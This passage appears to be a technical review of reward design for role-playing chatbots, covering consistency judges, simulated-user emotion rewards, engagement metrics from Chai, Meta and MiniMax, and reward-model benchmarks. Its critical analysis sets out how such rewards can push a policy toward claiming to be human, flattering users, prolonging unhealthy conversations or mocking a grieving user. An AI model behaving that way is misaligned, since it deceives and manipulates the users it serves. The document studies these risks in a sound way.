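To train a role-playing policy, HER-RM compares each new reply with one from a frozen earlier version. The policy receives +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. On CoSER, a role-play test that an LLM judge scores out of 100, an ordinary Qwen3-32B scored 22.9. The policy scored 50.9 after imitating prepared role-play examples and 53.1 after training with the reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating the examples. The reward added about two points overall and three for fidelity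 to the character.

R4, the system by Wang and colleagues, also lets the judge look things up. The researchers had GPT-4o split novels into scenes and extract each character's traits, emotions, relationships and goals. While it reasons, the judge can search this material before choosing the better reply. During its own training, the judge earns

$$r = a + 0.1f + 0.1ac - 0.05(1 - a)$$

where $a$ is 1 for the correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $f$ is 1 if the output has the required format, and $c$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the reasons support the verdict. In the right format, a correct verdict with convincing support earns 1.2, and a correct verdict with no support earns 1.1. A wrong verdict earns 0.05 however well the judge argues for it. This goes a little further than Li and colleagues, who rewarded only the verdict of their story judge. But $c$ measures whether the reasons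 fit the verdict, and reasons can fit a verdict and still be false.

The judge agreed with people on 87% of 1,000 new pairs. This fell to 82.4% without the search and 76.3% without the reasoning. When both the judge and the policy could search general material instead of material about the character, the judge's accuracy was 75.1%, slightly lower than when neither could search.

To turn these comparisons into a reward, R4 compares every reply in a group with every other. If Maren's reply beats two of the three others, it earns 0.67, plus a small bonus for format. GRPO then reinforces the better replies. This training raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on CharacterEval's consistency measures from 53.4 to 64.6 out of 100. When three annotators ranked replies in 500 dialogues, they put the trained model first 68% of the time and GPT-4o 22% of the time. The policy could also search the material, so the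 gains can't be attributed to the reward alone. The method works best for characters from books. For Maren, the only material to search would be her profile and the conversation.

### A reward at every turn

A character can also change so gradually that no single reply looks wrong. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) observed this in language models that play people, such as patients for training an AI therapist. A model playing a depressed patient would often become cheerful after a few turns, as if cured. They suspect that the usual training to be helpful and harmless is a partial cause, because it pushes models towards overly cheerful characters. In the same way, Maren might get over her brother's death after one kind sentence from the user.

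They defined three measures. In each case, an LLM judge $J$ answers 1 if two things are consistent and 0 if they aren't. For a profile $P$ and a character's lines $r_1$ to $r_T$, the first two are

$$C_{\text{profile}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t), \qquad C_{\text{lines}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

$C_{\text{profile}}$ is the share of lines that agree with the profile, and $C_{\text{lines}}$ is the share that agree with everything the character has already said. Because the formula takes the minimum, a line fails the $C_{\text{lines}}$ test if it contradicts even one earlier line. If Maren says on turn 4 that her mother taught her to swim and on turn 9 that she never learned, both lines may fit her profile, but the later one fails.

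For the third measure, a language model writes questions about the character, such as "Does Maren trust the navy?" After each turn, the judge compares the answer that the conversation suggests with the answer in the profile. This can catch gradual changes, such as Maren growing a little friendlier towards the navy in every reply without contradicting herself outright.

In open-ended chat, Llama-8B-Instruct rarely contradicted its earlier lines, scoring 0.99 for agreement with them, but it often didn't match its profile, scoring only 0.62. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore used agreement with the profile as the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO that estimates how much reward to expect instead of comparing a group of replies. The judge scored every turn, and the policy's input included the whole conversation so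 far.

Training increased agreement with the profile by 58.5% in open-ended chat, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, in relative terms, compared with the untrained model. The researchers also describe this result as a fall in inconsistency of more than 55%. The improvement held in conversations of up to 60 turns. Most of this evidence comes from the same measure that served as the reward, though people also rated ten of the trained models' dialogues and confirmed the improvement.

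### Characters who should change

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes. A patient who recovers for a good reason no longer matches the profile, and neither does Maren if she lights the lamp for a navy ship after its surgeon saves her life. The definition of character consistency allows for such changes because it includes the character's history in the story, which a reward that compares each line with a fixed profile leaves out.

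*ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a character behaves as they should at a particular point in a story. From 19 novels, the researchers built 570 descriptions of how a character changes in one respect, such as a value or a relationship, with the chapters in which each phase begins and ends. They then wrote 4,854 test scenarios. Each scenario poses the same question at every phase, with a different reference answer for each phase. In one, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. Early in the series Harry should refuse, later he should hesitate, and by the end he should agree.

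All six models in the main test did best when they received a description of the character's development up to the current chapter. They scored 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100 higher with this description than with the next best kind of background, which for some models was a set of passages from the novel. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the advantage was only 0.5 points in scenes from the book but 7.7 points in situations outside the book's world. Users of interactive stories mostly invent their own situations, so a short account of who Maren is by now may be more useful to a policy or a judge than a collection of earlier scenes.

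Song and colleagues also used their scoring as a reward for training. A judge compared the character's action and reasoning with the reference for the current phase, and GRPO reinforced the replies with the highest scores. A different judge's overall score on new novels rose from 60.2 to 68.2 out of 100. Three judges each scored the trained model about nine points higher for fitting individual phases. Their scores for how well the character developed from one phase to the next were mixed, with one rising by 5.7 points and the other two falling by 5.0 and 5.8. The reward covered one phase at a time, so training did not directly reward getting the whole development right.

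The reference answers reflect one reading of each novel, and the researchers concede that others are defensible. An interactive story has no reading to start from, because what Maren becomes depends on what the user does. A judge would have to decide whether an event was big enough to change her. Being saved from drowning probably is, and a compliment probably isn't, but reasonable readers would disagree about many cases in between.

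### Liars and cruel characters

Maren's lie about having no oil left doesn't harm coherence, but a consistency reward can still penalise it. If her profile mentions ten full barrels of oil in the cellar, a literal comparison marks the line as an error. A question-and-answer test does the same, because the conversation suggests that she has no oil. To score the line fairly, a judge has to consider whether she has a reason to lie and would lie to this person.

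HER has characters write out their private thoughts, which its reward model reads along with the spoken words to help tell a lie from a mistake. If Maren thinks "He mustn't look in the cellar" and then says that the oil is gone, the reward model can recognise a lie. If she thinks that the barrels are empty, the thought itself contradicts her profile. This only works if the thoughts are a reliable guide to the character, and a policy trained to score well could add a thought to excuse a mistake.

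When a character is cruel, staying in character can conflict with other qualities that developers reward. Suppose a user playing a grieving widow meets a captain who lures ships onto the rocks and robs the dead. In character, he would mock her. But CharacterEval also scores empathy towards the user, so the same mockery that raises his consistency score may lower his empathy score. If a developer trains on the sum of the two scores, the result may be a captain who talks like a villain but behaves gently.

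Making fidelity the only reward can also favour replies that hurt the user. If the user stops playing and writes that their own brother drowned last month, a captain who jeers at this is perfectly consistent with his profile, but he is hurting a real person. Abdulhai and colleagues write that consistency alone "is not a proxy for ethical or beneficial behavior".

### A character asked whether it is human

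Honesty conflicts most directly with staying in character when a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a real person. Maren's profile describes a lighthouse keeper who has never heard of language models. A reward for sticking to the profile's facts and the limits of her knowledge would therefore favour a reply in which she insists that she is human.

A model has reason to stay in character, because the user chose to take part in a story and the app may already state clearly that its characters are AI. Song and colleagues write that users want to feel they are dealing with a living character, and an unexpected reminder that it is AI spoils this. The question may also be part of the story. A superstitious smuggler could ask Maren whether she is human because he thinks she is a ghost, and a notice about AI would ruin the scene.

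The argument for honesty is that users who accept a story's false statements about lamps and barrels haven't agreed to be misled about who they are talking to. Someone who asks in earnest has either missed the app's notice or begun to doubt it. Several researchers who build these systems want such limits. Song and colleagues ask apps to disclose when a character is AI-generated. Du and colleagues also recommend clear disclosure and warn that more convincing characters could make emotional manipulation easier. Tang and colleagues want apps to detect when users become too dependent.

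The argument for honesty is stronger when the question is sincere, because wrongly staying in character does much more harm than wrongly stepping out of it. Stepping out when the user was only playing spoils a moment, and Maren can be back in the next sentence. But a user who really wanted to know and got an answer in character may go on confiding in someone who doesn't exist, or make plans around her. When it's unclear whether the user is playing, a short honest answer followed by a return to the story is safer. For the same reason, the model should drop the captain's voice for a kinder one with the user whose brother drowned.

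A consistency reward would train the policy in the opposite direction. Suppose Maren claims to be human in three of a group of four replies, and each earns 1. In the fourth, she truthfully says she is an AI character and earns 0. GRPO would give each false reply an advantage of about +0.58 and the truthful one about −1.73, so the policy would become less likely to answer honestly the next time someone asks.

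## Three meanings of engagement, and how each becomes a reward

Maren can stay in character in every line and still bore the user, so developers also reward engagement. The word has three meanings. Judged appeal is how engaging a rater or an LLM judge finds a reply. The user's emotion is how the conversation makes the user feel. Behavioural engagement is what the user does, such as answering, staying, asking for a different reply or returning the next day.

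The three kinds of engagement often rise together, but one can rise without the others. Suppose Maren lights the lamp at last, the cutter's crew reach the shore, and one of the sailors tells her that he tried to save her brother. The user is moved, writes "Goodnight, Maren" and closes the app. A judge would probably rate the scene highly, and the user feels good, but a program that counts messages records only that the conversation has stopped.

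Another user can't sleep and doesn't want to be alone, so he and Maren have been chatting about the weather for two hours. A judge would rate this conversation as dull, and the user may feel worse than when he started, but he has sent 200 messages. The message count would rise further if Maren begged him not to go.

Appeal and emotion can differ in a sad scene. If Maren reads her brother's last letter aloud, the user may cry and still think the scene is the best part of the story.

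Real users also have long conversations that do them no good. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses conversations in which users developed delusions while talking to chatbots. Some of these users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who were already attached to the chatbot may have both stayed longer and written more such messages. But a reward based only on length would score these conversations highly.

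### Asking raters what is engaging

Developers can train a reward model for appeal on pairs of replies, as they do for coherence and character. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

Meta's annotators see the character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and rank the replies by how engaging they are. Some annotators work from conversation logs, and others chat with the character themselves and judge each reply as it arrives. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases. Before training the reward model, the researchers filter the pairs to limit differences in length and number of emojis, because otherwise the model might learn to score replies higher for being longer or having more emojis. The reward model's score is the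 main reward when they train the policy, most recently with GRPO.

Meta's actual goal was behaviour, which the researchers measured in separate week-long tests. Randomly chosen users got the new model while others kept the old one. The researchers compared two quantities:

- Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the week, such as days, in which a user was active.
- Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all.

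Depth leaves out inactive users, so it can fall when a new model attracts many casual users, even if nobody chats less than before. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025 improved on the previous model, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. For the other version, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, but breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Judged appeal was therefore a useful guide to behaviour in this product, though a high score didn't guarantee more use.

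An LLM judge can also score appeal. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) uses a rubric that scores each reply from 1 to 10 for responding to what the user said and for encouraging further dialogue or reflection. If the user's message doesn't call for engagement, as with a farewell, the judge enters "N/A". This rubric is for evaluation, but a developer who turned it into a reward would need the same exception. Otherwise Maren's "Goodnight" would score poorly for failing to prompt another message, and the policy would learn to answer every farewell with a question.

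Raters also relate to the story differently from users. An annotator comparing two replies has no history with Maren and isn't talking to her to recover from a bad day. He can recognise a gripping line, but he has to guess how it would affect someone who has talked to her every evening for a month.

### A simulated user with an emotion score

A judge can bring feelings into the reward by scoring how caring a reply is. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project to train AI companions, adds an empathy score to a score for sounding human. Reward models that generate text produce both scores. But a very sympathetic reply can still leave the user feeling patronised.

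Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, base the reward on the user's reaction instead. The name stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards, and the user is a simulation. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays someone with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish. One simulated user wants practical advice, for example, and another wants someone to listen. After each reply from the policy, the simulator goes through these steps:

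1. It writes out what the reply was trying to convey, whether this fits the user's hidden wish, and how someone with this personality would react.
2. It chooses a change between −10 and +10 and adds it to the user's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100.
3. It writes the user's next message in a mood that matches the new score. The message may hint at the wish but may not reveal it.

At 100, the user says thank you and goodbye. At 0, the user gives up. Otherwise the conversation stops after at most ten turns. If $e_T$ is the emotion score at the end, the reward for the whole conversation is

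$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

For example, a simulated user who has recently lost his brother starts with a score of 50. The policy first sends him a list of grief counsellors, and his score drops by 4. It then asks what his brother was like, which adds 8, and later follows up on a detail from his answer, which adds 7. If the conversation ends there, his score is 61 and the reward is 0.61.

Because the reward depends on the final score, a bad moment in the middle doesn't lower the reward as long as the user recovers. This would suit an adventure in which Maren frightens the user before she rescues him, but it would suit a tragedy less well, since a user who ends in tears would have a low score even if he loved the story. The simulator's instructions reduce this problem a little by defining the score as a mixture of mood and participation, so that it also reflects whether the user enjoys the conversation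 and is involved in it.

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 such scenarios and tested it on 100 new ones. The best version used PPO and wrote down its thoughts before each reply:

| Result on the 100 test scenarios | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Conversations that reached 100 | 2% | 42% |
| Conversations that ended below 10 | 76% | 9% |

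A much larger model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, scored 79.9 on the same test. Without the written thoughts, PPO reached only 61.7. In casual conversation, which was not part of the training, the best version's score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. Its score on a maths test fell slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

### What a simulated feeling can stand for

The emotion score predicts how a certain kind of person would react to a conversation, which gives it advantages over a general rating for empathy. Someone who wants advice and someone who wants to be heard need different replies, and the simulator can reward each accordingly. It can also assess a whole conversation before a real person is exposed to a bad one. The score allows for a good ending, because the policy receives the maximum reward when a user leaves fully satisfied.

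The researchers call the score verifiable because the simulator derives it from written reasoning about the user's personality and goals. This is a weaker sense of "verifiable" than in mathematics, because a reader can check whether the reasons fit the number but can't check the number against a real person's mood. Wang, Ma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the score correlates strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy, but the correlation might weaken once a policy has trained for hundreds of steps to raise the score.

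The same kind of simulator supplied both the training reward and the main test, so the rise to 79.2 shows that the policy learned to please users simulated this way. How much of the improvement real users would feel depends on how closely the simulated users resemble them.

One difference may be that the simulated users were easy to please. The researchers say the standard simulated user could react well to general encouragement even when the reply missed the user's hidden wish. They also built a more demanding version that concealed more and accepted 33% of supportive moves instead of 52%. Training with the demanding version gave worse results, even when the test users were equally demanding. On that test, the policy trained with it scored 44.7, while one trained with the standard version scored 59.6. The researchers suspect that a demanding user gives a weak policy too little positive feedback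 to learn from. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train on simulated users who are more easily satisfied than real people.

*EIBench* (2026), a later benchmark for calming angry users, tries to correct for this. It tracks anger and trust separately and instructs the simulated user not to accept apologies too quickly. A polite but generic reply can change a score by only 1 or 2 points. A change of 3 to 5 points requires a reply that addresses the user's actual concern, and a change of 6 to 8 requires a real shift in the user's attitude.

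Even an accurate prediction of someone's feelings wouldn't show that the reply was good for them. In 66 of RLVER's 500 training scenarios, the users believed they had done nothing wrong and wanted the policy to agree. In another 57, they wanted sincere praise for what they had done. So for about a quarter of the users, approval raised the score whether or not they deserved it. For example, a smuggler who left his crew to drown and wants to hear that it wasn't his fault would be happiest with a reply that told him it wasn't.

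Other scenarios worked against this. In 66 of them, users wanted help reflecting on their own behaviour, and in another 66 they wanted a critical analysis of what had gone wrong. During training, the policy praised users more often, and praise became more effective at raising users' scores. The policy also expressed deeper understanding more often, with about an eightfold increase in the best version. Praise can be deserved, so these counts alone don't show that the policy had learned to flatter.

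Comparing simulated users with real ones would at least show where the predictions go wrong. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) makes this comparison at 9,484 points in recorded conversations. The simulator reads the conversation up to that point and writes the user's next message, and a judge checks whether the message criticises the assistant when the real user did. A simulator that does well on this test better predicts users' visible reactions. Developers still can't use it to learn what users felt but never put into words, or whether someone was glad the next morning that they had stayed up talking to Maren.

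### Early rewards for length and laughter

Apps already record the behaviour of real users. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) were among the first to train chatbots on it, in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. The policy learned offline, from a fixed collection of past conversations, without trying out new replies on people during training. The collection contained about 45,000 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply.

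They designed some 30 rewards from these conversations, one of them for length. In a conversation of $N$ turns, an earlier reply at turn $n$ received

$$r_n = \gamma^{N-n} N$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the credit for replies further from the end. With five turns and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, the fourth reply earns 2.5, the third 1.25 and the first about 0.31. Longer conversations earn more in total, and most of the credit goes to the replies near the end.

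Users could also vote individual replies up or down, and the researchers used these votes to check their rewards. Conversation length was no higher for upvoted replies, so they left it out of the combined reward for their main models and tested it separately.

Laughter did correlate with upvotes. The program rewarded the chatbot when the user's next message contained strings such as "ha" and "lol". The chatbots trained on this reward became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with the others, which the researchers measured by counting stock phrases such as "you're right", "you'll be okay" and "it will get better". People also type "haha" when they are pleased or want to be polite, and the program counted that as laughter too, which may be why kind words earned the reward.

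Neither reward improved the chatbot overall. People rated each chatbot on five qualities, for a total score out of 35. The chatbot trained on length scored 13.6 and the one trained on laughter 13.0, while the same language model without reinforcement learning scored 18.6. The models repeated themselves more after reinforcement learning, probably because the collection of conversations was small, so the low ratings may reflect the training method more than the choice of reward.

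### Chai's test with real users

Three years later, Irvine and colleagues had far more data from Chai's app and could test their rewards on live users. Their main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. For a set of sessions $\mathcal{D}$, with $|C|$ user messages in session $C$, it is

$$\text{MCL} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{D}} |C|$$

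A few very long sessions can raise the mean session length a lot. For example, three sessions with 2, 3 and 25 messages have a mean length of 10, although two of the three users left almost immediately.

To label replies for length, the researchers counted a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least $K$ more messages. In a conversation with $N$ replies, reply $i$ gets the label

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N - i \ge K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

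Suppose a conversation with Maren has five replies and $K$ is 2. The user sent at least two more messages after each of the first three replies, so those replies each get a 1. He sent only one message after the fourth and none after the fifth, so both get a 0.

This is almost the reverse of the 2020 formula. Jaques and colleagues gave the most credit to replies near the end because the conversation had lasted that long, while Chai's rule penalises the last replies because the conversation stopped there. Both rules are based on the idea that long conversations are good, and neither accounts for why the user left. If Maren lit the lamp in her fourth reply and said goodnight in her fifth, the two replies that completed the story get the same label as two dull ones. They would also get that label if the user left because their train had arrived.

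The reward model's score is its estimate of the probability that a new reply would be labelled 1. In best-of-4 selection, Maren's candidates might score 0.58, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.49, so the user would see the second reply, which scored 0.74. If users in the logs usually kept writing after an unexplained knock at the door, replies that include one will tend to score highest, even when the story ought to end.

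In the live test, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models over 30 days. One predicted whether the user would continue for at least two messages, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the retry button, and the third predicted whether both would happen. Each model served a different group of new users, and another group used the same chatbot without a reward model. Day-30 retention is the share of users who were active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The table gives the changes relative to the group without a reward model.

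| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Share of replies retried | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 out of 1,000 users had still been active on day 30 without a reward model, about 112 would have been active with the first, 125 with the second and 130 with the third. The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 percentage points each way, so the difference between the first two is probably real, but the difference between the last two could easily be chance.

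Length and retention are both proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the developer wants. Here, a company that looked only at length would have chosen the reward for continuing and dismissed the reward for avoiding retries as nearly useless, even though the latter raised retention about twice as much. The combined reward had the highest retention, with somewhat less length than the reward for continuing.

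Fewer retries can't fully explain why people come back, because the share of retried replies fell by about the same amount in all three groups, and fell most in the group with the lowest retention. Perhaps some of the extra messages came from users correcting a confused character, which makes a session longer without making anyone keen to return. The test didn't examine the content of the conversations closely enough to settle this.

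Retention doesn't measure what users got out of the app either. Irvine and colleagues describe it as the overall measure that companies often want to optimise, and a chatbot that people try once and abandon would score poorly on it. But it would also count the lonely user who talks to Maren about the weather every night as retained, and someone who finished a wonderful story and went back to his friends as lost.

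The star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies, are closer to a measure of what users thought. Since 84% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum, they did little to identify exceptional replies. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but one that predicted whether it would get four lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Avoiding replies that people disliked seems to have mattered more than finding ones they loved.

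The models in this study were small by current standards, with a 6-billion-parameter chatbot and reward models built on GPT-2. Each tenfold increase in logged examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added about 5. A company with many users has an advantage that is hard to match, because its logs grow every day.

### What companies do with behaviour now

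MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reported in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* (2026) that users press the regenerate button mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love. They may have nothing against the first reply and simply want the moment to be perfect. Chai's labels had counted every retried reply as a failure. If MiniMax is right, some of those replies were good, and came in the scenes users cared about most.

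MiniMax trained its role-play model, M2-her, on such behaviour, but the signals come from a large team of annotators. They use the real apps and act as stand-ins for ordinary users. The company records when they regenerate, like or dislike a reply, how long they stay and how many turns they take. It then processes the signals before training:

- It groups the annotators by how active they are, how they interact and when they use the app, so that the habits of one group don't pass for a preference about replies.
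- It analyses which signals help to predict satisfaction. The length of a session in time turned out to be a good predictor, and the number of turns a weaker and noisier one.
- It removes examples that fall below a minimum standard of quality, even if the annotator enjoyed them. A garbled reply can be funny, but the model shouldn't learn to garble.

The finding about turns makes sense, because a misunderstanding adds turns and a single absorbing reply may take several minutes to read. But a session can also be long because someone left the app open or struggled to stop using it. MiniMax publishes no figures for this comparison and doesn't explain how it measured satisfaction. People paid to use the app may also stay for different reasons than people who use it in their own time.

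MiniMax then uses the processed signals as rewards for reinforcement learning. It reports that training on the raw signals pushed models towards clickbait or bland, average replies. Even with clean data, the model began to repeat a few safe patterns, often by its second pass through the data. The company therefore monitors how varied the model's output is and stops training when variety drops sharply. It then puts the new model into the apps, collects fresh signals and repeats the process.

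MiniMax also found that comparing models by user behaviour is slow. A live test could take a week or more. Long-term users often rejected a better model because their favourite character suddenly sounded different, so a drop in use after an update may reflect the change itself rather than a worse model. For faster results, the company built an automatic test, Role-Play Bench, which checks simulated conversations for mistakes.

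Meta is more cautious about using behaviour as a reward. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict real users' reactions, including whether someone would continue within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. In a small study, both predictions largely agreed with the reward model based on annotators' rankings. The researchers still judged these predictions unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, and use them only to help choose good replies for the policy to imitate.

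Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave the thumbs-up to the full answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, drew positive reactions at different rates from others, so a model could score well by recognising the topic without judging the reply. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed before the latest reply.

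Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them a good night. Rewarding thumbs-up would therefore encourage these pleasantries, while rewarding continued conversation would score the same goodnight as a failure.

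## How closely the scores match human judgement

A reward for coherence, character or engagement is useful only if people agree that the high-scoring replies are better. The standard check is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of replies in which the reward model gives the higher score to the one people preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on these pairs, compared with 25% on StoryRMB's sets of four stories.

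Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. If people preferred Maren's refusal over her sudden change of heart, a model that scores them 2.01 and 2.00 is counted as correct, and so is one that scores them 5 and 1. Accuracy also depends on how hard the pairs are. Almost any reward model can tell a good reply from a garbled one, so the same model may reach 90% on a test made up of such pairs and 60% on a harder one.

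### What RoleRMBench contains

Ding and colleagues built their test, RoleRMBench, from the test and validation portions of four role-play datasets: CoSER (drawn from 771 books), CharacterEval, CharacterBench and RoleMRC. Where a dataset had no ready-made pairs of replies, the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote alternatives. It also reworded the human-written replies, because annotators sometimes marked these down for looking less polished than machine-written text. Rewording cut disagreement among annotators from 14.2% to 2.8%.

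DeepSeek-V3.1 then removed pairs that didn't fit the ability they were supposed to test, such as a pair about scene changes in which the scene never changes. Three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in natural language processing, compared the replies in each remaining pair on seven role-play abilities and five general standards, including correctness and verbosity. A pair stayed in the test only if one reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. A majority vote settled disagreements. Of 1,000 candidate pairs, 713 passed the automatic filter and 172 passed the human one.

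This rule makes the labels trustworthy, but it also removes trade-offs from the benchmark. Suppose the annotators think that Maren's refusal fits her character better but that lighting the lamp moves the story along better. Neither reply wins outright, so they discard the pair. A reward model in use has to score such pairs all the time, and RoleRMBench doesn't test whether those scores match the choices people would make.

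The table compares three models on the seven abilities: InternLM2-20B-reward, which had the highest average of the existing reward models; GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge; and RoleRM, which Ding and colleagues trained for role-play. The numbers of pairs follow from the percentages. For example, 70.37% is 38 right out of 54.

| Ability | Pairs | InternLM2-20B-reward | GPT-5 | RoleRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
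| Narrative: opening a story, advancing it, working in the user's ideas | 54 | 70.4% | 69.4% | 90.7% |
| Scene transition: moving smoothly to another time or place | 66 | 72.7% | 65.9% | 90.9% |
| Role consistency: keeping the character's identity and tone | 71 | 67.6% | 66.2% | 80.3% |
| Instruction following: doing what the user asks, or refusing in character | 50 | 76.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Safety: avoiding harmful content without leaving the role | 59 | 66.1% | 60.2% | 91.5% |
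| Multi-turn coherence: remembering and not contradicting earlier turns | 63 | 68.3% | 66.7% | 82.5% |
| Attractiveness: holding the user's interest with expressive language | 68 | 75.0% | 62.5% | 88.2% |
| Reported average | | 70.58% | 67.55% | 88.32% |

Two of the 17 existing reward models averaged about 47% accuracy, slightly below chance. On the 50 instruction-following pairs, one of them got only 16 right, so it usually gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected.

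### How much 431 pairs can show

The whole test has only about 431 pairs. For a model that gets a share $p$ of $n$ pairs right, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 65% on the 54 narrative pairs has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the model's accuracy on a much larger set of similar pairs could plausibly be from 52% to 78%. For an average near 70%, the margin is about 4 points. The 3-point difference between InternLM2-20B-reward and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance, and the two averages of 47% are consistent with guessing.

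The test is also too small to show which ability is hardest to judge. Ding and colleagues report the sharpest drop in the narrative category, but the 17 existing reward models averaged about 60% there and about 57% on role consistency. A different selection of pairs could reverse that order. RoleRM's lead of almost 18 points over the best existing model is much too large for the choice of pairs to explain.

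### How RoleRM learned to rank replies

RoleRM started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small general-purpose language model. Ding and colleagues trained it on their annotators' rankings. If an annotator puts five replies in the order A, B, C, D, E, a developer can turn the ranking into pairs in three ways:

- Neighbouring pairs compare each reply only with the next one down, such as A with B and B with C. This gives four pairs.
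- Best-and-worst pairs compare A with every other reply, and every other reply with E. This gives seven.
- Full pairs compare every reply with every other one, which gives ten.

Training on neighbouring pairs did not stabilise. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the weak signal from replies close in quality. Annotation errors are also most likely in these pairs, because it's easier to confuse second place with third than first with fifth. Training on best-and-worst pairs led to quick progress and then fluctuating results. Training on full pairs improved accuracy for two passes through the data, then lowered it slightly.

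Cleaner labels made both methods more stable. Even experienced annotators found it hard to rank all five replies. When a ranking was uncertain, several experts rechecked only the best and worst replies and dropped the cases they couldn't decide. Adding these checked pairs improved the model further. The final version was also trained on 50,000 dialogues from existing role-play datasets and more than 100,000 general-purpose preference pairs.

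### Where the 18 points come from

The paper puts RoleRM's gain over the best existing model at "over 24%". This is a relative increase, the 17.7 percentage point difference in accuracy divided by the other model's accuracy of about 71%. RoleRM got about 12 pairs in 100 wrong, compared with about 29 for the best existing model.

Another reward model built on the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but trained on general preferences, averaged 65.06%, so most of the difference must come from the training data. That data taught RoleRM either to recognise good role-play or to recognise what these particular annotators like.

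Ding and colleagues kept the training pairs separate from the test pairs, so RoleRM couldn't have just memorised the answers. But the two sets are closely related. Part of the training data comes from the same four datasets as the test, and the guidelines for ranking replies list the same seven abilities. If the additional training pairs also set a human-written reply against a machine-written one, RoleRM may have learned cues from how the researchers produced the pairs, much as an early version of StoryReward learned superficial marks of human prose. InternLM2 and GPT-5 had no comparable training.

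Other reward models, such as HER-RM, have done much worse on unfamiliar tests. CharacterRM averaged only 61% on RoleRMBench, even though one of the benchmark's four sources is CharacterEval, the test CharacterRM was built for. RoleRM might therefore lose a good part of its lead on pairs from new stories, labelled by different people under different guidelines. Keeping most of its lead on such pairs would be much better evidence of a general skill. For a single app, learning the annotators' taste is fine as long as the users share it.

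### Can a judge tell who is speaking?

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LLM judges can recognise a character at all. The model reads a line from a named character, a reply from an unnamed one, and four character profiles, or five in one part of the test. It then estimates how likely each character is to have given the reply. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time with four profiles and 20% with five. The dialogues come from English novels, Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a subject to audiences ranging from children to fellow experts.

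The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time, and GPT-4o only 40.9%. In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and someone answers that Harry is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Harry's thoughts suggest the speaker is Ron, but a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Ron a probability of only 10% and Hermione 75%, because the measured tone seemed more like hers.

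Twenty people scored 90.8% on a different selection of 50 items, which Zhou and colleagues chose from cases where the model DeepSeek-R1 was confidently wrong. Because the items differed, the people's score can't be compared directly with Gemini's.

The main test is also harder than ordinary dialogue. The researchers started with more than 110,000 items and removed every one where another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer a probability above 50%, which left about 28,600. Some items list the same character under two names, such as "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn". When that character was the correct answer, Qwen-max could split its probability evenly between the two names, leaving neither above 50%, and the item would stay in the test. These duplicates may have made some models look worse than they are. Gemini had the right answer among its top two choices 92.6% of the time.

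A judge that scores Maren's reply normally knows that Maren is speaking, so it doesn't have to identify the speaker. But the weakness shown in the Harry Potter example still matters for a character reward, because a judge that relies on tone could approve a blunt, gloomy reply as typical of Maren even if it includes things she couldn't know.

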